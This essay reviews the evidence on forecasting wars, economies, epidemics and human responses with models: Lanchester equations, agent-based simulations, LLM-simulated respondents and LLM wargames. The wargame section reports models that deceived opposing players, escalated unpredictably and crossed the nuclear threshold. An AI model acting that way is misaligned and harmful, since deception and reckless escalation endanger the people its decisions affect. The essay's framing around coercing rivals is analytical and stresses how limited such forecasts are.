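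Analysts had little chance to test the law until they had daily figures for both sides of a battle. Researchers compiled one of the best sets, covering 15 days of the 1943 tank battle at Kursk, from German and Russian archives (Dinges, 2001). Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, fitted several versions of the equations to these data and to similar records from the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well or did consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already found that neither the square law nor its main rival, the linear law, fitted the whole of that campaign.

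Lucas and Turkes concluded that the choice of law hardly matters, because all the laws give about the same result with the right constants. That is true of the battle used to set the constants, but may not be true of the next one. Under the linear law, which suits a series of one-to-one fights, aA − bB stays constant instead. Suppose analysts know only that 1,000 units once beat 800 and had 600 left. The square law fits if the two sides were equally effective, and the linear law fits if the losing side was half as effective. If the same armies meet again with 1,000 units against 1,200, the square law predicts that the 1,200 will win with about 660 left, while the linear law predicts that the 1,000 will win with 400 left.

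Despite these results, many analysts use the square law by default for large modern battles. Stymfal (2022) traces the habit to a 1954 study that fitted the law to the Battle of Iwo Jima. Tests of complete campaign models are even rarer. Lawrence (2019), in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases*, writes that the US Army's check of one such model against the Ardennes data was among the few real validations done outside his own institute. The army has since stopped using that model.

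### From the firing range to the battlefield

Even a correct equation needs realistic values for a and b, and test ranges give values that are much too high. David Rowland, a British defence researcher, worked on this problem using exercises in which soldiers fired harmless laser pulses at each other. *David Rowlands Stress of Battle* (2019) describes how the equipment, developed in the 1970s, let analysts monitor a mock battle as it happened and then compare the results with records of real combat.

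According to Curry, Rowland found that performance falls tenfold from the range to a realistic exercise and tenfold again from the exercise to battle, so even an exercise with real soldiers overstates a weapon's effect by a factor of about ten. Curry gives the example of a sniper who hits 95 per cent of targets at 300 metres on the range, 9 per cent in simulated combat and 1 per cent in battle. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* also draws on Rowland's work but reports a smaller loss, with small arms in combat achieving one-seventh to one-tenth of their theoretical effectiveness. The two accounts may start from different baselines.

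If both sides lose effectiveness equally, Lanchester's equations predict the same winner after a longer battle. If only one side's effectiveness falls tenfold, that side needs about 3.2 (√10) times as many units to compensate. Training, fear and surprise can affect the two sides very differently, and Biddle's account of the Gulf War is an extreme case. A planner who takes both sides' figures from test ranges would miss that difference.

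### What better AI could and could not fix

Some of these failures come from playing too few games, and AI could fix those. Suppose a plan has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster. A staff that plays it once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but only a 3 per cent chance if it plays ten times. With thousands of runs, it would also be easy to recognise when a result came from an unlikely series of dice rolls.

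AI players could also try strategies that people overlook or don't dare to use. For example, when Kaiser Wilhelm II took part in German staff games before the First World War, his side always won. Language models can already take the players' roles, but this doesn't show how closely their decisions resemble those of real leaders.

AI might also learn more from existing records. The Ardennes and Kursk databases contain 1,705 and 753 files on air operations, and in 2019 Lawrence wrote that nobody had used them for anything beyond some preliminary work at his institute. Weather forecasting shows that old data can hold more useful information than experts expect.

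Repeating a wargame can't correct a mistake that every run shares. If German officers had played Otto a million times with the same 300 Soviet divisions, the results would have agreed closely and still been wrong. A better reasoner might have questioned that figure, since a country of that size could raise more troops. It is much harder to see how anyone could calculate the morale of an army that has not yet fought, or the performance of an enemy's secret weapon. Spies and satellites can supply some of this information, but only by observing the real enemy.

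An enemy can also change after planners observe it, as the Japanese did before the Marines' failed forecast. If both sides have good AI, the defender can run its own games to look for the attacker's best plan, then prepare a response that the attacker's games don't include.

There are also few wars to learn from. Dupuy and his successors made public forecasts for the Gulf War, Bosnia and Iraq, and count all three as successes. But the Dupuy Institute points out that experts who are right two-thirds of the time would get three in a row about 30 per cent of the time. Experts who are right nine times in ten would do so 73 per cent of the time, so they are only about 2.5 times as likely to produce such a record.

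Evidence is scarcer still for new kinds of conflict. Curry (2026) notes in *Playing the future* that cyber conflict lacks the rich campaign histories available for conventional war, so researchers repeatedly game the known operations. An AI can find a flaw in a rival's software by studying an exact copy, but it would have even less evidence for predicting the rival government's response to an attack than forecasters had before the Gulf War.

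## Forecast records of agent-based models

Wars are too rare to show how often wargames are right. But economic figures come out every quarter, and governments counted cases and deaths every week during the COVID-19 pandemic, so forecasters can repeatedly score simulations of economies and epidemics. Many of these simulations are agent-based models, in which simulated people or firms follow rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. Anyone who wanted to compute how a rival's economy or population would react to a plan would probably start with a similar model.

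### Building and running a model

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates the Austrian economy at full scale, with about 8.8 million agents.

The agents follow simple rules. Households spend a fixed share of the income they expect. Shoppers pick firms at random, but are more likely to pick a firm that is large or cheap. A firm goes bankrupt when its debts exceed its assets. To decide how much to produce, firms predict the economy's output with a first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

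x_t = αx_(t−1) + β + ε_t

Here x_t is the logarithm of output in quarter t, α measures how strongly one quarter carries over into the next, β is a constant and ε_t is a random shock. Agents re-estimate α and β as new figures arrive.

To calibrate the model, Poledna and colleagues took the number of people outside the workforce from the census, tax rates from government accounts, and the inputs each industry uses from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The simulation starts from the real state of the economy in a chosen quarter. In each simulated quarter, agents form expectations, firms borrow and hire, goods are bought and sold, and the program updates everyone's accounts. Because many steps involve chance, the team ran each forecast 500 times and averaged the results.

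### Matching the past

Barbara Bergmann's early agent-based model, published in 1974, could match American economic statistics from 1967 to 1970, according to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona's *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024). Later modellers mostly checked whether their simulations produced familiar patterns, such as booms and busts. Poledna and colleagues call this a weak test, because a model with enough adjustable constants can produce almost any pattern.

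Suppose that recessions in one model begin when banks stop lending, and in another when frightened households stop spending. If both match past recessions equally well, the record can't be used to choose between them. But in the first model rescuing the banks would end the next recession, and in the second it would do little.

Out-of-sample forecasts are a harder test if there is a baseline to compare them with. When a country's economy usually grows by about 2 per cent a year, a forecast of 2 per cent every year will seldom be far wrong.

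### Forecasts for Austria

Poledna and colleagues made forecasts from 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019 and compared their model with four others. The simplest was an AR(1) fitted directly to GDP growth. The second, a vector autoregression (VAR), predicts several series at once and lets each affect the others. The third, a vector error correction model (VECM), does the same but also pulls series that usually move together back towards their normal relationship when they drift apart. The fourth was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the type central banks commonly use, in which households and firms plan optimally. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the GDP forecasts, in per cent, calculated from the published comparisons.

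| Quarters ahead | AR(1) | VAR | VECM | DSGE | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

At three years, the agent-based model, which simulates 8.8 million agents, had about half the error of the VAR. The AR(1), a single equation, did about as well as the agent-based model, and the VECM had the smallest error at every horizon. None of the agent-based model's differences from the AR(1) or the VAR in forecasting GDP was statistically significant.

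The model may have tied with the AR(1) partly because of its design. Its simulated firms choose their output using an AR(1) forecast, and when α is close to 1, as it was here, their expectations are largely self-fulfilling. Much of the model's forecast may therefore be, in effect, an AR(1) forecast.

Agent-based models had rarely been good enough to compare with standard methods, so matching most of them was still an advance. The model also forecasts individual industries, though not always accurately. Three years ahead, it did better than a VAR in six of ten sectors, but its error for real estate was almost four times as large as the VAR's.

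Poledna and colleagues then gave the models the actual future values of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's three-year forecast error fell from 2.97 to about 1.26 per cent, and the autoregression's fell from 2.89 to 1.44. Adding these values improved the forecasts far more than replacing the single-equation autoregression with a model of millions of agents.

Nobody has those facts in advance. Even the ordinary forecasts used revised statistics that were not yet available at the time, because Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late. Someone modelling a hostile state would have older and rougher figures, some of them deliberately falsified.

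### Other countries and the 2008 crisis

Results vary when researchers apply this kind of model to other countries. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of it with a simple autoregression in many EU countries, forecasting up to a year ahead from each quarter of the 2010s. The agent-based model predicted investment notably better in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the autoregression was often more competitive for GDP and inflation.

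*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) tested an improved model of Austria. It predicted consumption well from 2015 to 2018, but every model tried in the study failed to predict investment. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) reports forecasts for Italy that were comparable to those of basic statistical models. A planner could not have known from one of these studies which quantities the next model would predict correctly.

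The best argument for agent-based models is that they might predict a crisis, which extending a trend can't do. In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) report that their model of the euro area predicts the start of the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis without an outside shock, and that it outperformed their benchmarks. If this result holds up, it is an advantage over the usual models, which failed to predict that crisis. But Hommes and Poledna built their model knowing that the crisis had happened, and evaluating a model that can generate crises also requires a record of how often it predicts crises that don't happen.

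### Jaraiz's small model and the calm years

Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, asks how little data and computing an agent-based forecast needs. His model has about 2,000 simulated workers. Its only data about a country are one input-output table and two published figures, the size of the workforce and the normal rate of unemployment. Workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms close when they run out of money. The simulation runs until the simulated economy resembles the table, which usually takes 20 to 25 simulated years. It then runs freely for 12 more months, and the trend in those months is the growth forecast for the following year.

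For Austria, the average error over 2011–2019 was 1.22 percentage points, compared with 0.79 for the International Monetary Fund. Jaraiz emphasises a lower figure, 0.42, which covers five "normal" years and leaves out 2012 to 2015, when the euro area's debt crisis and its aftermath held growth down.

The lower figure flatters the model. Its forecasts for the four omitted years were all between about 2.5 and 3.2 per cent, while actual growth was about 1 per cent or less. A model that nearly always predicts healthy growth will look accurate if one removes the years of weak growth. Forecasters have to publish before they know what kind of year is coming, so the error they should expect is

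P(calm) × (error in calm years) + P(crisis) × (error in crisis years)

The average error was 2.22 points in the four crisis years and 0.42 points in the five calm years. Weighting each by its share of the nine years gives 5/9 × 0.42 + 4/9 × 2.22 = 1.22, the original average.

Even in the calm years, the model had little advantage over a guess. Jaraiz calculates that predicting 2 per cent every time would have given an error of 0.54, and five years are too few to tell that apart from 0.42. Over all nine years, the same guess would have been wrong by about 0.8 points on the Austrian growth figures he lists, so it would have beaten the model. (He scored the model against a slightly different series, but the gap is too large for that to matter.)

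The problem is clearer for Germany, where the forecast was too high in all nine years, by 3.7 points on average. A constant guess of 2 per cent would have been off by less than 1 point. Jaraiz suggests that the model overestimates how much Germany can export when its customers are in trouble. However, simulating three of those customers alongside Germany barely changed the error, and forecasts for France, which trades less, were also much too high. He also suspects a feedback between households' wealth and their spending in the model. The forecasts for Sweden were better, with an error of 1.27 points over nine years. Testing the model only on Austria and Sweden would therefore have given no warning of the errors for Germany.

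Jaraiz argues that extra agents and computing add little, because his model is about as accurate as a far larger one in normal years. Over the full nine years, though, the larger model's error was only 0.51 points. That version of the larger model was given the actual figures for trade and government spending, so the comparison is further evidence for the value of data.

### Epidemic forecasts

Epidemic forecasts lose accuracy quickly because infections multiply. If a model overestimates the weekly growth factor by 10 per cent, its forecast is 10 per cent too high after one week, 46 per cent too high after four and more than three times too high after twelve.

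*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) collected forecasts from 13 teams in real time over ten weeks in late 2020, using scoring rules fixed in advance. Two teams used agent-based models of Poland. The table compares their average errors with those of a simple baseline.

| Weekly figure for Poland | MOCOS (agent-based) | ICM (agent-based) | Baseline |
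|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 13,273 | too few forecasts | 28,164 |
| Cases, 2 weeks ahead | 31,610 | too few forecasts | 52,890 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 194 | 752 | 437 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks ahead | 420 | 1,881 | 834 |

One agent-based model had half the baseline's error in forecasting deaths, and the other did much worse than the baseline, although part of its poor score is a penalty for weeks it missed. Both teams simulated the same epidemic, so knowing that a model is agent-based is little help in predicting how accurate its forecasts will be.

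Even the better model was overconfident about cases. The true number should have fallen within its forecast ranges 95 per cent of the time, but it did so in five of ten weeks for forecasts one week ahead and three of nine for forecasts two weeks ahead.

Some teams' models beat the baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only over shorter periods. Deaths are probably easier to predict because most people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected. A similar project in the United States combined many teams' forecasts into one. In September 2021, its organisers dropped case forecasts beyond one week and hospitalisation forecasts beyond two weeks from their main combined forecast because these had proved unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

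### Projections months ahead

To look further ahead, modellers usually project what would happen under stated assumptions. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) scored 14 rounds of such projections, made with several types of model. Most rounds had four scenarios, for example combining high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant.

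The assumptions held for an average of 22 weeks before an unanticipated variant became dominant. To judge the models separately from the assumptions, Howerton and colleagues scored only the scenarios and weeks that had turned out closest to reality, 31 per cent of the total. This is a sensible way to test the models, but nobody could have identified those weeks in advance, as with Jaraiz's calm years.

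On that selection, the combined projections scored 39 to 58 per cent better than assuming that current levels would continue. Their scores were about 1.4 times as bad as those of four-week forecasts for cases and hospitalisations, and twice as bad for deaths, though the four-week forecasts used more recent data.

The projections were weakest when cases, hospitalisations or deaths were rising, correctly identifying only 24 per cent of these periods. They also missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though the scenarios had assumed roughly the right infectiousness for the variant. Howerton and colleagues think this was partly because people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer.

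The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better and even beat the four-week forecasts for cases and hospitalisations. By then, modellers had early data from South Africa, where the variant was already spreading, and people's behaviour was fairly stable. Modelling helped American officials learn more from those data, but the data could be collected only after an outbreak had begun somewhere.

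### Predicting the effect of an intervention

All of these scores concern what happened. A strategist needs to know what a particular action would change, which is a different question:

effect = outcome with the action − outcome without it

*Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* estimates the cases that more vaccination would avert by subtracting one simulated scenario from another, but only one of the two can occur. Suppose a model projects 100,000 cases without a vaccination drive and 60,000 with one. If the drive goes ahead and there are 60,000 cases, the forecast for that scenario was exactly right, but the drive may have prevented 40,000 cases or none, because nobody saw what would have happened without it.

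A good forecasting record therefore doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of an intervention. In both Poledna's and Jaraiz's models, firms combine their inputs in fixed proportions. If a blockade halved a firm's supply of an essential component, the modelled firm would have to halve its output once its stocks ran out. A real firm might redesign the product or buy smuggled components. In an ordinary year the components arrive, so the assumption causes little forecast error. Someone using such a model to plan a blockade would be relying on an assumption that its forecasting record hadn't tested.

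Agent-based models can simulate how a blockade affects firms, which an autoregression can't do because it represents neither. Jaraiz tested his model on a large disturbance by giving it the timetable of Austria's COVID-19 restrictions. Simulated GDP fell by 4.6 per cent in the first year and actual GDP by 6.6 per cent, a fair result for a model with so little data. In the second year, simulated GDP grew by 13.5 per cent and actual GDP by 4.6 per cent. The simulated firms raised output to meet all unmet demand as soon as the restrictions ended, whereas real businesses faced broken supply chains and cautious customers. The model was better at predicting the direct effects of closing businesses than at predicting how people would respond afterwards.

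Searching a model for the best intervention makes such errors worse. To test their software, Meligrana and colleagues had it adjust 17 constants, including tax rates and household habits, to make the simulated Austrian economy grow as fast as possible. GDP rose by about 150 per cent in four quarters, far faster than any real economy grows. They meant only to check the calculations, and no government could set all of those constants. But a planner who searched the model for the best policy would run into the same unrealistic behaviour, much as a robot trained in simulation learns to exploit the simulator's flaws.

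The modeller's choices can also decide which strategy wins. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examines a simulation in which a central planner competes with a market. The planner did better in all ten original test worlds, with an average loss of 0.10 compared with 0.31 for the market. A program that searched for attacks to reverse this ranking failed in all five attempts. But in a typical world about 41 per cent of industries had no firms in the market version, and the code fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. The program could vary factors such as corruption and cyber disruption but not these rules, so its failure was weak evidence that planning is better.

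The economist Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Agents that re-estimate α and β allow for a little of this, but they always use the same equation. Real traders would drop it as soon as they heard that a port had closed, and a hostile government would look for the response that did the most damage to the plan.

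Better AI could write more realistic rules and calibrate them with far more data. It would still need observations of how people respond to comparable actions. A health ministry can get these by trying a measure in one region first, but an attacker who tried out a blockade would give the target time to prepare. Fixed rules also can't produce a response that nobody thought to program, which is one reason some researchers now use language models as the agents.

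## Experiments comparing simulated people with real people

Persuasion, bargaining and coercion work only if people respond as the planner expects. Language models can write a response to almost any situation described to them, so researchers now ask them to answer as a particular person or type of person would. They call the result a simulated respondent, or a digital twin if it represents one real person using data about them.

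The prompt usually describes the person and then asks a question. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that the reply isn't a random draw from the people who fit the description. The model has learned patterns in text and fills in what such a person might plausibly say, which works best on subjects that people have discussed at length. Its replies also vary less than real people's do, so a large simulated sample looks more precise than it is. The expected squared error of a simulated average is

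b² + s²/n

where b is the model's bias, s is the spread of its replies and n is the number of simulated respondents. Running a million of them makes the second term tiny but leaves b² unchanged, and it takes a comparison with real people to find out how large b is.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

The best-known favourable evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the tests, which showed how consistent they were.

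The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model information about each participant, removed the survey questions that overlapped with that information, and had the model answer the rest as that participant.

| Way of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
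| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The first version of the study reported that its simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as participants' own repeat answers. This sounds better than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent on the same scale. A fairer measure is how far the simulation gets from that simple guess towards the repeat answers:

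(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

Covering two-thirds of the distance is still a good result, since Claude had not seen anyone's answers to the questions it was predicting.

The economic games are closer to bargaining, and there, adding interview and survey answers didn't make the simulations more accurate. Players decided how much money to share, whether to trust another player and whether to cooperate. With each choice put on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations that used only demographic facts and 0.29 for those that also used the answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money.

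### Predicting the results of experiments

A planner may care more about what would change people's minds than about what they think now. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative range of Americans under each condition, and used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

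The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised those results. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlation was lower but similar to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

Correlation measures whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones, but not whether the predictions are the right size. GPT-4's predictions were generally too large, and Park and colleagues found the same with Claude. Across their five experiments, the effects in the best-informed simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects, but even these simulations typically overstated the effects by a factor of 4.9. At that ratio, a campaign predicted to change the minds of 20 people in a hundred would change about four.

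Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the 70 experiments using a very simple baseline, a prediction that the intervention does nothing. They calculated

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of predicting zero)

GPT-4's skill was only 0.10, meaning its squared error was 10 per cent lower than that of predicting no effect every time. Shrinking the predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments raised skill to 0.66. GPT-4's predictions contained a lot of information about which messages work better than others, but turning them into usable numbers required results from real people.

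They also found that GPT-4's prediction matched the real effect to within 0.2 standard deviations, with statistical confidence, for 58 of the 156 effects that the original researchers had set out to test. For 42 of the 58, a prediction of no effect would also have matched. The other 16 are much better evidence, because a simulation that ignored the intervention would be expected to produce only one or two such matches.

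Models can also underestimate effects, so shrinking every prediction won't always help. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. Real participants' beliefs about other people's views moved by an average of 0.351 standard deviations, while simulated participants' beliefs moved by 0.065. Applying GPT-4's correction here would have made the prediction less accurate.

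Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) went beyond surveys in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicting the outcomes of 78 per cent of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. Their method was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which often come up in political persuasion.

### Digital twins and new questions

Park and colleagues mostly tested their simulations on established surveys and experiments. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on new studies. They made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and habits of thought. They then put both the people and their twins through 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share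 an article or apply for a job.

The average correlation between people and their simulated twins was about 0.20, so differences between the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629.

These results look much worse than Park's, but part of the difference comes from the measure. Park's first study calculated correlations across one person's answers to many questions, which are high if a simulation captures what nearly everyone likes and dislikes. Peng and colleagues calculated them across many people's answers to one question, which tests whether the twins reproduce the differences between people. The information given to the simulations also mattered. In their rerun, Park and colleagues found that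 simulations with interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the real person than with a generic simulation, whereas Peng's twins were closer to the generic model.

Peng and colleagues report that the twins' answers varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes and leaned heavily on demographic stereotypes. The twins were more favourable to technology than real people were, and generally too rational and well informed. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, so a twin of a radical leader might be less reliable than the average score suggests.

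People tend to stick with whichever option is already selected for them. The simulated twins showed this effect strongly in a classic psychology experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had learned the expected result from published research. Reproducing famous experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what people will do in an unfamiliar situation, such as one created by a strategy that nobody has tried.

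Group averages are usually easier to predict than individuals because errors about different people can cancel out. Suppose 700 people in a town of 1,000 support a policy. A model that wrongly classifies 200 supporters as opponents and 200 opponents as supporters still predicts 70 per cent support, although it is wrong about 400 people. A propagandist may need only the average, but someone trying to coerce a particular leader can't rely on errors cancelling out.

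Even the simulated averages in Peng's studies differed from the real ones by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from asking only about ten real people. Asking a few dozen ordinary consumers would be better than simulating them. Ten honest answers from a rival's cabinet would be very valuable, but nobody has shown that a model can simulate a cabinet as well as it simulates the American public.

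### Why realistic answers can give the wrong effect

A planner without experimental data might check a simulation by seeing whether its answers look like real ones. This check can fail, because the errors with and without the message may not cancel:

error in the effect = error with the message − error without it

Suppose that real people's support for a policy averages 60 out of 100, and 62 after they read a message. One model gives 70 and 72. Both answers are 10 points too high, but the 2-point effect is exactly right. A second model gives 59 and 65. Someone who compared only the answers would choose the second model because its answers are much closer to the real ones, but its 6-point effect is three times the real effect.

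Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether language models that predict people's answers well also estimate treatment effects well. They simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. The models predicted individual answers about as accurately as two standard regression methods fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the effects were about twice as large, at roughly 9 points compared with just over 4. Across countries, errors in predicting answers and errors in estimating effects were only weakly correlated (0.10).

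Choosing the most realistic simulation could make estimates of a message's effects less accurate. Li and Ji tried several prompts and compared the simulated answers with those of real people who had received no message, as a planner without experimental results would have to do. The prompt that included examples from similar respondents produced the most realistic answers, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. In the worst case, the error in how much a message changed people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a theory of values and beliefs, made the estimates more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, but a planner choosing by realism would not have consistently selected it.

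The simulations were worst at predicting what people would do, as opposed to what they would say. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in one model's ordinary simulations and 0.75 when that model was given the theory-based prompt. When Li and Ji reversed a message's argument, the predicted beliefs generally shifted in the right direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. All three models were small and older, so newer ones may do better. But this weakness would matter a great deal in coercion, because a threat's success depends on what its target does.

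A prompt can also change more than its author intended. Random assignment in a real experiment makes the groups alike except for the intervention, but rewording a prompt may change other things about the situation a language model simulates. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui (2023) gives the example of a prompt that raises a product's price. The model may respond as if competing products cost more too, so simulated buyers seem less put off by the increase than real ones would be. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes a related problem, "user drift", in which the intervention changes what kind of person the model simulates. Similarly, a prompt that mentions a military threat could lead the model to simulate a more hostile kind of rival, as well as a threatened one.

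### Simulated societies

Some researchers let many simulated people interact. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early example, a town called Smallville with 25 language-model agents that remembered events, made plans and talked to each other. Over two simulated days, news of a Valentine's Day party and a mayoral candidate could spread through their conversations. The share of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 17 to 74 per cent.

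Such agents have no written rules to inspect, which makes the simulation harder to check. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed how 35 studies of this kind had validated their models. Twelve relied mainly on people or language models judging how human the agents seemed, 14 on looking for familiar patterns such as echo chambers, and 12 on comparisons with human data. Some used more than one main method. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous studies failed to show that their models were accurate enough for their intended purpose.

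Simulations can reproduce a real behaviour but get its strength wrong. One simulation in the review reproduced Reddit users' tendency to follow the first vote on a comment, but its agents followed that vote more strongly than people do. Someone who used such a simulation to plan how to spread a rumour would probably overestimate how far it would travel.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, show that trivial design choices can also decide the result. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose ten times whether to cooperate. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 5. They described the same payoff-maximising player in plain prose, as a list or as a table. Changing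 only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but moved another model's rate by only 1 percentage point.

Ye and colleagues therefore want researchers to vary such details deliberately and report which results stay the same, with stricter checks for claims about policy. A result that changes with the format can't reliably predict a rival's behavior, though a stable one could still be wrong.

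Businesses already use simulated people for more modest aims. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, describe 12 projects for companies and treat the results as hypotheses to test on real users. In one project, simulated clients compared two revisions of a contract. When the prompt included detailed descriptions of the clients, acceptance was 17 percentage points higher for the first revision than for the second. Without the descriptions, acceptance was 16 points lower for the first revision, although the researchers had also assembled the prompt differently. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, also accept simulated societies for exploring ideas under certain conditions, but conclude that current methods can't support precise forecasts.

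### A test against a real war

Few simulated societies have been tested on data from outside the period used to build them. In one exception, *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) simulated 195 Telegram channels and calibrated the simulation on messages from March to May 2025. They then compared it with the channels' posts from June to August, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel.

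The simulation tracked daily changes better than statistical baselines, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.64. It also reacted to the war without being told to. But it underestimated the shock of the war's first day, when the real channels posted 10,201 messages about the conflict, nearly five times as many as on the busiest day in the calibration data. The simulated channels also forwarded messages too widely, wrote too much about the conflict at other times and produced text that was far more uniform than the real messages.

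This is encouraging evidence about simulating how media react to news, though the simulation received outside news as an input and didn't have to predict the war itself. The language model may also have already read about the war, even though the summer's messages were kept out of the calibration. Predicting how news channels will cover an attack is also much easier than predicting whether a government will retaliate.

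### Language models in wargames

Wargames come closer to that second problem. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same game. The models and the experts made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts in particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. When the models simulated the players' discussions, the players agreed with each other far too easily.

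An earlier experiment by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, but Kenneth Payne of King's College London found something similar with newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. They reasoned about each other's beliefs, tried to deceive each other, and readily crossed the nuclear threshold. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose to give way.

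This does not show that real leaders rarely give way to nuclear threats. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human players, the other two studies compared models with each other, and none compared a model's forecast with a later crisis. Human players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, so even a model that matched the players perfectly could be wrong about how commanders would act. The results may also depend on small details of the prompt, as results did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

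Past crises are an imperfect test of a simulation. Larooij and Törnberg describe WarAgent, a simulation whose agents play countries in a historical war. Its developers checked whether the agents formed the same alliances and declared war on the same countries as in the real war. But language models have read about famous wars, so they may repeat what happened without being able to predict it. The best test would be to record the simulation's forecasts for many minor disputes before anyone knows how they will end.

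### Stronger models, private data and live conversation

Newer models alone have not closed the gap. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on data from the same people. None beat the ordinary GPT-4.1, whose correlation with people reached only 0.23 at its best setting. In the rerun of Park's study, a much newer model given only demographic facts did hardly better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. These results would be expected if the main obstacle is missing information, because even a better model cannot work out most of a person's opinions from their age, sex and politics.

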